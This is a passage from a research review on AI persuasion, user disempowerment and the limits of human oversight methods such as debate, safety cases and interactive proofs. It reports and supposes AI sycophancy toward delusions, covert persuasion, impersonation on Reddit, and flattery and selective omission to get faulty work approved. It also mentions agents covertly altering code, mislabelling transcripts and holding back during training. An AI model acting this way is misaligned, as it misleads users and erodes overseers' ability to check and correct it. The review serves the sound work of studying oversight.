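| Beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically hands moral judgment to the AI | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | none found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

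Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up roughly 40 percent of use.

The rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but even one-level errors can greatly distort the rate of severe cases because they are so rare. For example, if 1 percent of conversations are truly moderate and 0.05 percent are severe, rating just one in twenty of the moderate ones as severe would double the reported rate of severe cases.

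In the summaries of these conversations, the AI usually distorted beliefs by agreeing emphatically with what the user already suspected, and it rarely made things up. Some users asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. Others asked whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel, or what to text someone they were dating, and seldom pushed back on the answer. Nothing in the summaries suggests that the AI was pursuing a hidden objective, so these cases don't fit a definition of manipulation as covert steering, though they could still fail the counterfactual test.

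A transcript can't establish whether the AI caused a person's belief. Someone may have believed that his neighbours were spying on him long before he opened the chat, and the record doesn't show what he would have believed if the AI had disagreed. Reviewing transcripts is also better at finding blatant distortion than skilful distortion. A model that reads only the transcript can recognize that an AI has encouraged someone to think he is a prophet. But it can't visit a forest to check whether it is scrubland, so a plausible lie about the forest would probably pass as accurate information.

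### Regret as a benchmark

Some users returned to a conversation to say they regretted following the AI. They had sent partners or relatives messages the AI had drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues count such remarks as evidence that the users' actions didn't match their values.

Her later view then serves as the informed benchmark, much as hindsight ratings did in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment. She now knows how the other person reacted, and she judges by her own values. But regret also depends on luck, because the other person may reply angrily to a thoughtful message or forgive a bad one.

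Most people who regret a message probably never tell the chatbot, which is one reason Sharma and colleagues consider their counts a lower limit. A more basic problem is that people who are still deceived feel no regret, so regret is least useful as a measure where the distortion has worked best. Most users who acted on false beliefs, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, went on believing them. The researchers could count these cases only because the beliefs were outlandish enough for a reader to recognize as false.

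Users' ratings have the same weakness. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average on all three scales. So did conversations in which the user had visibly taken on a false belief. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments were rated below average, but those signs often included expressions of regret, so the low ratings partly follow from the definition. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and no one knows how the same users would have rated an AI that challenged them.

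A developer who trained directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would reward some of this behaviour. Sharma and colleagues checked whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would reward it too. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the AI to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected replies took over the user's judgment about as often as the average reply did, so the reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour on these prompts.

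If researchers contacted a random sample of users a month later, they would reach people who never came back to complain. To learn anything from those who were still deceived, they would first have to tell them the facts, as Costello and colleagues did with conspiracy theories. Researchers can do that only when they know the facts themselves, and they rarely know, for example, whether a user's partner really is "toxic".

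### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, controlled the chatbot, so they could measure what people would have thought without the AI's influence. They built their own service and paid American registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to different versions of the chatbot. For 1,422 people, they secretly instructed it to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone). It could raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. Everyone else had the ordinary chatbot, and 632 of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

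Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The covert effect was barely detectable, with a 95 percent interval from zero to 0.069.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of its conversations with the covert group. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group hadn't encountered it, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's version of the service. Even then, 40 percent never saw basic income mentioned.

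To estimate the effect on people the arguments did reach, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by 0.51, because the secret instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points:

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51}\approx 0.07\text{ standard deviations}.$$

This is twice the overall effect but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Rarity therefore accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold difference, leaving a factor of five due to something else.

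Length is a likely reason for the tenfold difference. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. Timing probably matters too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. The estimated covert effect on those reached was 0.14 among people who had talked about a relevant subject in the last 24 hours, and 0.087 among people who had done so in the last week. These groups weren't randomly chosen, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits an effect that fades. Velez and colleagues had planned to survey everyone again after four weeks but dropped the plan because the covert effect was so small. The tenfold difference is therefore between a fresh effect and a partly faded one, and a later survey might have found a smaller one.

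More arguments didn't seem to help. People whose earlier conversations contained the most openings heard 2.4 times as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

The covert group used the chatbot as much as the others and trusted it about equally. They agreed slightly more that it was biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade people without being noticed. They also suggest that outside auditors could catch such a company by sending a chatbot the same prompts over time and comparing the replies. This would reveal a new instruction, but not a slant present from the start.

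The artificial setting could bias the result in either direction. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the researchers paid people to chat and steered them toward economics, all of which should make persuasion easier. But they also kept the instruction mild, used models with no special training in persuasion, and warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information. As in other experiments on policy questions, the result shows that the models influenced participants, but not that they harmed them.

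### Advice about a donation

In November 2026, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested advice on a decision involving real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

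People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by around 0.9 standard deviations on each. Yet their average donations were similar, at £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the AI could still have reduced donations by a third. The published statistics imply a 95 percent interval for its effect, compared with no advice, that runs from a cut of about £10 to a rise of about £1.

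The AI was not instructed to persuade anyone, so this result doesn't conflict with the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the AI was trying to raise money. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to split the prize, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed the person's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. An adviser that mostly endorses people's plans won't change them much, so the similar donations don't show that people can resist an AI that pushes for a different choice.

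With both kinds of adviser, people who felt that the adviser agreed with them found it less manipulative. Asking people in a survey whether an AI manipulated them may therefore partly measure whether they felt it agreed with them.

### Whether the audience has to listen

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that experiments exaggerate AI's persuasiveness because participants have signed up to pay attention. Tadepalli looks for signs that AI is as persuasive outside studies and finds almost none. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending, but Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. One campaign had a chatbot text voters, and 1.7 percent replied. Of those, 10 to 20 percent stayed in the conversation for an hour or more,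 which is at most about 3 in every 1,000 voters contacted.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise considers getting people's attention the hard part. AI can write messages for almost nothing, but Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included.

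The election results are weak evidence, since many things move voters and an advertisement isn't a conversation. The text-message figures and the eight-week experiment are much better, because they directly measure how few people an AI reaches. A covert experiment on Reddit points the same way, because the people its AI persuaded had asked for arguments. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers from Zurich posted AI-written replies in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts, some of which posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, changed more minds than about 98 percent of ordinary users. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability between a typical person's and a typical professional's. But the laboratory results may carry over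 quite well when people are already listening, as they were on this forum.

That is the main reply to Tadepalli, who limits the claim to politics and social media. Someone who asks an AI for help at work has already given it her attention. The covert chatbot could bring up basic income only when it had an opening, but the agent that steered professional analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment had preferences about the questions they were working on. Unlike the analysts, Sharma and colleagues' users weren't in a study, and some of them asked Claude what to say to a partner and then sent what it suggested.

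People may also be less guarded with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant discussed a matter of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, with an AI that took the opposite view. Some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in trying to persuade a machine.

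The LessWrong post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* goes further and suggests that people may become unable to avoid AI influence, because AI will shape what they and their allies see, including in their social media feeds. A commenter on the post objected that the danger for decision-makers is better described as a temptation to defer to a competent adviser on every question than as persuasion. An AI that people defer to doesn't need to win an argument, so tests of how well it argues could miss most of its influence.

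The reply to Tadepalli seems right about attention, but attention alone doesn't produce influence. Maier and colleagues' participants discussed their decision with an adviser they trusted, with no clear effect, probably because the adviser seldom opposed them. For an AI to change a decision, the subject has to come up, the AI has to favour something the person wouldn't have chosen, and the person has to go along with it. Political persuasion usually fails at the first step, and the donation advice mostly failed at the second. In the analysts' experiment, the researchers arranged the first two conditions, and most analysts went along with the AI.

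In a smaller experiment before their main study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot on their own service, so the subject was certain to come up. The chatbot gave some participants a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This effect is several times that of eight weeks of passing remarks about basic income, though the comparison is loose because the topic was different and the discussion was a single assigned task.

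The users in Sharma and colleagues' records raised their subjects without being paid to, but the records can't show how much the AI influenced them. A field experiment could measure this influence at work by repeating the analysts' experiment, including its coin flips, with consenting employees and an assistant they already use.

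## Whether laboratory results carry over to people who oversee AI

An informed benchmark shows whether a person reached the right judgment, while manipulation is about how she reached it. Researchers who rely on the benchmark can therefore miss manipulation that led to a right judgment, or mistake a wrong judgment for evidence of manipulation when there was none.

### Where the benchmark misleads

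Suppose an engineer must decide whether to approve an update to the software that runs a town's water pumps. The AI that wrote the update tells her that someone with her experience will see at once that it is sound, and she approves it without opening the test results. The update is sound, and a colleague who had studied the results for a day would also have approved it, so the benchmark shows no gap between her decision and a better-informed one. But the same flattery might have got a faulty update through. An experimenter could test this by having the AI flatter other engineers who are reviewing a faulty one.

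Conversely, an honest argument can be mistaken for manipulation. If a pressure sensor has been reading low for a month, an AI can show an engineer every reading, explain its reasoning openly, and still lead her to set the pressure too high. Colleagues with a second sensor would disagree with her, and a tester who relied only on the benchmark would wrongly suspect manipulation.

An AI can also use true statements to mislead someone who still makes the right decision. Suppose the engineer asks the AI whether to keep using it to review code. It truthfully lists twelve serious bugs it caught last year but leaves out the nine it missed. Keeping it may still be sensible if the alternative is no review at all, so an informed colleague would agree with her decision. But she now believes the AI misses almost nothing, and she stops reading the code herself.

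In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show mathematically that a debate can allow this kind of influence even when the verdict is correct. In their model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and an opponent can challenge any that are too far from the truth. A debater who shades every report slightly in a chosen direction can stay within the tolerance and still win. Together, the reports carry information about something the judge was never asked to assess, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest checking for a consistent bias across many reports, which requires more work from the judge. The model measures only the information in the reports, so it doesn't show that a person would notice that information or be influenced by it.

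Some decisions have no benchmark. Two engineers who know all the facts can disagree about how many false alarms are worth tolerating to catch one more leak. If an AI talks one of them into the other's view, no expert can say whether it moved her toward or away from the right answer.

The benchmark can also fail if the informed judges got their information from the AI under test. A panel might spend a week reviewing the engineer's decision using the same AI's summary of the test results. If the summary omits the failed tests, the panel will probably agree with her, and its agreement will look like independent confirmation. Recchia and colleagues' first participants were in a similar position, because the AI was their only source.

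Checking the AI's method as well as the outcome, as Akbulut and colleagues did, would help in some of these cases. Someone who read the conversations would notice the flattery and see that the AI had been open about the sensor readings. On questions of value, the method may be the only thing a tester can assess. But every sentence in the list of caught bugs is true, so a reader would also need the full record to notice what was missing. The tester would also have to trace where the panel's summary came from.

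### How oversight differs from the experiments

Even with a sound benchmark, an experiment measures how often an AI misleads particular people doing a particular task. The rate could be higher or lower for an overseer at work.

Many participants were paid volunteers with little knowledge of the subject. Trained staff know more and have more to lose, so the laboratory figures are probably too high for questions within their expertise. But the difference may be modest, because most of the professional analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment followed the agent's randomly assigned preferences. Experts may also delegate more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. People made most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. The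 more people knew about the subject, the more work the agent did per instruction, which leaves an expert with more to check.

For long projects, the laboratory figures are probably too low. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a social-science study. The agent could calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups and report only the most surprising, and the finished paper might look fine. The research institute Data & Society (2026), drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, reports that people oversee such agents by setting limits and permissions beforehand, watching them work, and reconstructing afterwards what they did. Each practice has weaknesses, partly because agents act quickly across many systems.

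The number of claims matters too. If an overseer independently catches 95 percent of misleading claims, the chance that she misses at least one of 20 is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

Long projects also give contradictions time to surface, and faulty software may fail its tests. So the laboratory figures should be less misleading for work that someone can test along the way.

Experiments that assign an AI to lie measure how well its lies work but not how often it would lie by itself. They probably underestimate the success rate of lies by a system pursuing its own aim, because such a system could be honest until a lie would be especially useful or hard to detect. Judges in many consultancy experiments also knew that the adviser was wrong half the time, so they had more reason for suspicion than most overseers do. How often a system pursuing its own aim would lie is unknown. Anthropic has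 reported simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later results. These simulations show that models can behave this way but provide little evidence of how often they do so in ordinary use.

Figures from single conversations may also be too high or too low for someone who uses an AI for months. She may learn its weaknesses if she finds out when it was wrong, or come to trust it too much if she doesn't. Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment doesn't settle this, because its chatbot made only passing remarks about one political issue. According to Anthropic's summary of Sharma and colleagues' research, the people who lost the most independence to Claude had usually sought its guidance repeatedly on personal, emotionally charged decisions. Repeated use may have weakened their judgment, or they may have chosen to keep returning because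 they already doubted their judgment.

Most experiments with people also tested models whose behaviour stayed fixed. Training a model on its overseers' approval can reward misleading answers, so the laboratory figures are probably too low for models trained this way.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates made people more accurate, but the debating models had not trained against those judges. It is unknown how such training would change the benefit of debate, since it could improve the honest debater's rebuttals as well as the liar's tricks. Greater capability seems to make oversight harder whichever method people use. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by Engels and colleagues with four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Oversight succeeded less often in all four as the overseen system grew stronger, although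 debate did best for a given gap in ability.

### When no available person knows more than the AI

If an AI outperforms every available expert, no panel can provide a reliable benchmark, and overseers have to rely on the procedure they use to question it. In the most ambitious form of debate, an AI breaks a complicated claim into smaller ones, and its opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to settle. For example, a dispute about thousands of lines of code might narrow to which version of a software library a company has installed.

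In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described one way this can fail, which they had seen in the physics debates that Michael and colleagues mention. In what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, the honest debater knows that the liar's long argument contains a mistake but can't show the judge where it is.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a large number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method finds them efficiently. The liar says the number is prime, sorts the possible factors into ten groups, and claims that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. If only one group contains a factor each time, and the liar keeps dividing the chosen group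 into ten, the honest debater has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right six times in a row.

Saying that a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere doesn't help, because a liar can say the same about any honest one. A judge who checks a few steps will probably find nothing wrong with either argument. Checking the AI's method may not help either, since the argument can mislead without flattery or pressure, and the AI may be unable to identify the false step.

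Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, prover-estimator debate, removes the need to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one estimate and labels it too high or too low. It receives a reward if the label is correct, and the reward grows with the estimate's error.

In the example, the estimator can give each group a 10 percent chance of containing a factor. The prover can't find the factor, so it will probably pick a group without one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. At the next stage, the estimate may be off by only one point, so the prover gains little from a mistake it can't find.

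The protocol works only if honest arguments can withstand small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if

$$\Pr(\text{conclusion changes})\le \rho\,\epsilon$$

whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho=4$. If each study has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority verdict is wrong is at most 20 percent, even if the errors are related. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct has $\rho=100$. With a 1 percent chance of error at each step, the formula guarantees nothing.

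The protocol rejects a true claim if the honest prover has only unstable arguments for it. That is safer than accepting a false claim, but it makes the protocol useless for such questions. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds only on average over many questions. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one using the right answers, and nobody has yet shown that training would find such an estimator. An earlier version of the main theorem also defined stability incorrectly, and the researchers had to correct it.

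Li and colleagues improved on this in October 2026 with a protocol whose guarantee applies to each question. The second AI can win by showing that the prover's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, it picks one of the smaller claims at random, with some more likely to be picked than others, and the debate continues with that claim.

If each claim breaks into 99 smaller ones at each of five stages, checking everything would require examining about 9.5 billion claims. With $\rho=4$, the second AI would catch a lie at least once in 1,024 debates on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses people's answers without relying on any knowledge of how people reach them.

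These proofs treat the human answers as correct by definition. This seriously limits how well they apply to manipulation, because an AI that has narrowed the argument to one simple question could still mislead the person who answers it.

### What a developer would have to show

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what else a developer would need before relying on debate. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The agent works in an isolated data centre and sends back something like a research paper.

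The developer would have to show four things:

- training has made the agent good at debate;
- an agent that is good at debate gives mostly correct answers;
- continued training keeps it that way while it is in use;
- the errors that remain can't cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim depends partly on human judges. Their random mistakes should average out during training, but their shared mistakes won't. Buhl and colleagues propose debating each finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 20 percent chance of passing each debate and the judges' mistakes were independent, it would pass five debates in a row about 3 times in 10,000. But a false paper that exploits a bias all the judges share could pass every time.

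Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges in areas such as mathematics, where the answers are known, but caution that the results may not carry over to other subjects. They exclude questions that involve value judgments and warn that a paper of true but subtly misleading claims might pass. The company's staff would also get advice from a second copy of the system, which needs its own safety case covering persuasion, misleading advice and overreliance. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a model won't hold back during training, for example by never trying arguments that would earn high rewards. Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques can't support a strong safety case of this kind.

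*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers tend to use them to justify a system that already exists. The criticism applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues' argument, which starts with how to train the system and includes further training during use.

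### Error rates for human checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for people making mistakes when they check an AI's claims, which the debate proofs do not. In computer science, an interactive proof lets a weak verifier test a claim by questioning a much more powerful prover. In this paper, the prover is an AI and the verifier is a person who can make only a limited number of checks.

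In their main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, then repeatedly picks one at random and compares it with the original records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed. Suppose there are $J$ requirements and she carries out each check correctly with probability at least $c$. If the schedule has a conflict, the chance that it passes any one check is at most

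$$1-\frac{c}{J}.$$

With 100 requirements and $c=0.9$, each check has at most a 99.1 percent chance of passing a bad schedule. To bring the chance of wrongly accepting one down to 5 percent, she needs 332 passed checks:

$$0.991^{332}\approx 0.05.$$

Zhang and colleagues give her a budget of 20. Even checking each requirement once would take 100.

Each additional check also gives the organizer another chance to reject a correct schedule by mistake. If she is right 99.9 percent of the time, she needs 299 checks and is guaranteed only about a 74 percent chance ($0.999^{299}$) of accepting a correct schedule. This assumes that the AI always supplies the right records.

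To apply these guarantees, a developer needs an upper limit on how often each kind of check would pass a false claim even when a person does it correctly. The developer also needs lower limits on how often the AI gives usable answers and how often people do the checks correctly. In the schedule example, picking requirements at random provides the upper limit, but nobody has measured the human error rates.

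An ordinary experiment wouldn't be enough to measure the minimum success rate of a person's checks on an AI, because an average can hide checks that people often get wrong. The minimum must hold throughout the review, even if the AI presents accurate information in a way that makes checking difficult. A person who is right 99 percent of the time on average could be right much less often on the few checks that such an AI has made hardest.

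Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with AI models in both roles, without the formal checks that the guarantees require. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to GPQA questions, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6 to 9 percent of them. They also ran ordinary reviews on the harder questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet defended whatever answer it had given. Haiku accepted 32 percent of Sonnet's false initial answers unchanged and 25 percent of its true ones, so Haiku's approval was no sign that an answer was right. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the verifier accepted 37 percent of false answers and 73 percent of true ones. Reviewing an AI's answers may therefore help little when the questions are too hard for the verifier.

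Computer-checked proofs avoid this problem for claims that people can express formally. If an AI supplies a proof that a program such as Lean accepts, the overseer doesn't need to follow the reasoning or worry about how persuasively the AI presented it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring such proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence.

But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original claim, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A proof could establish that the water-pump software never lets the pressure exceed the limit in its specification. The engineer would still have to decide whether that limit is safe for the town's old pipes.
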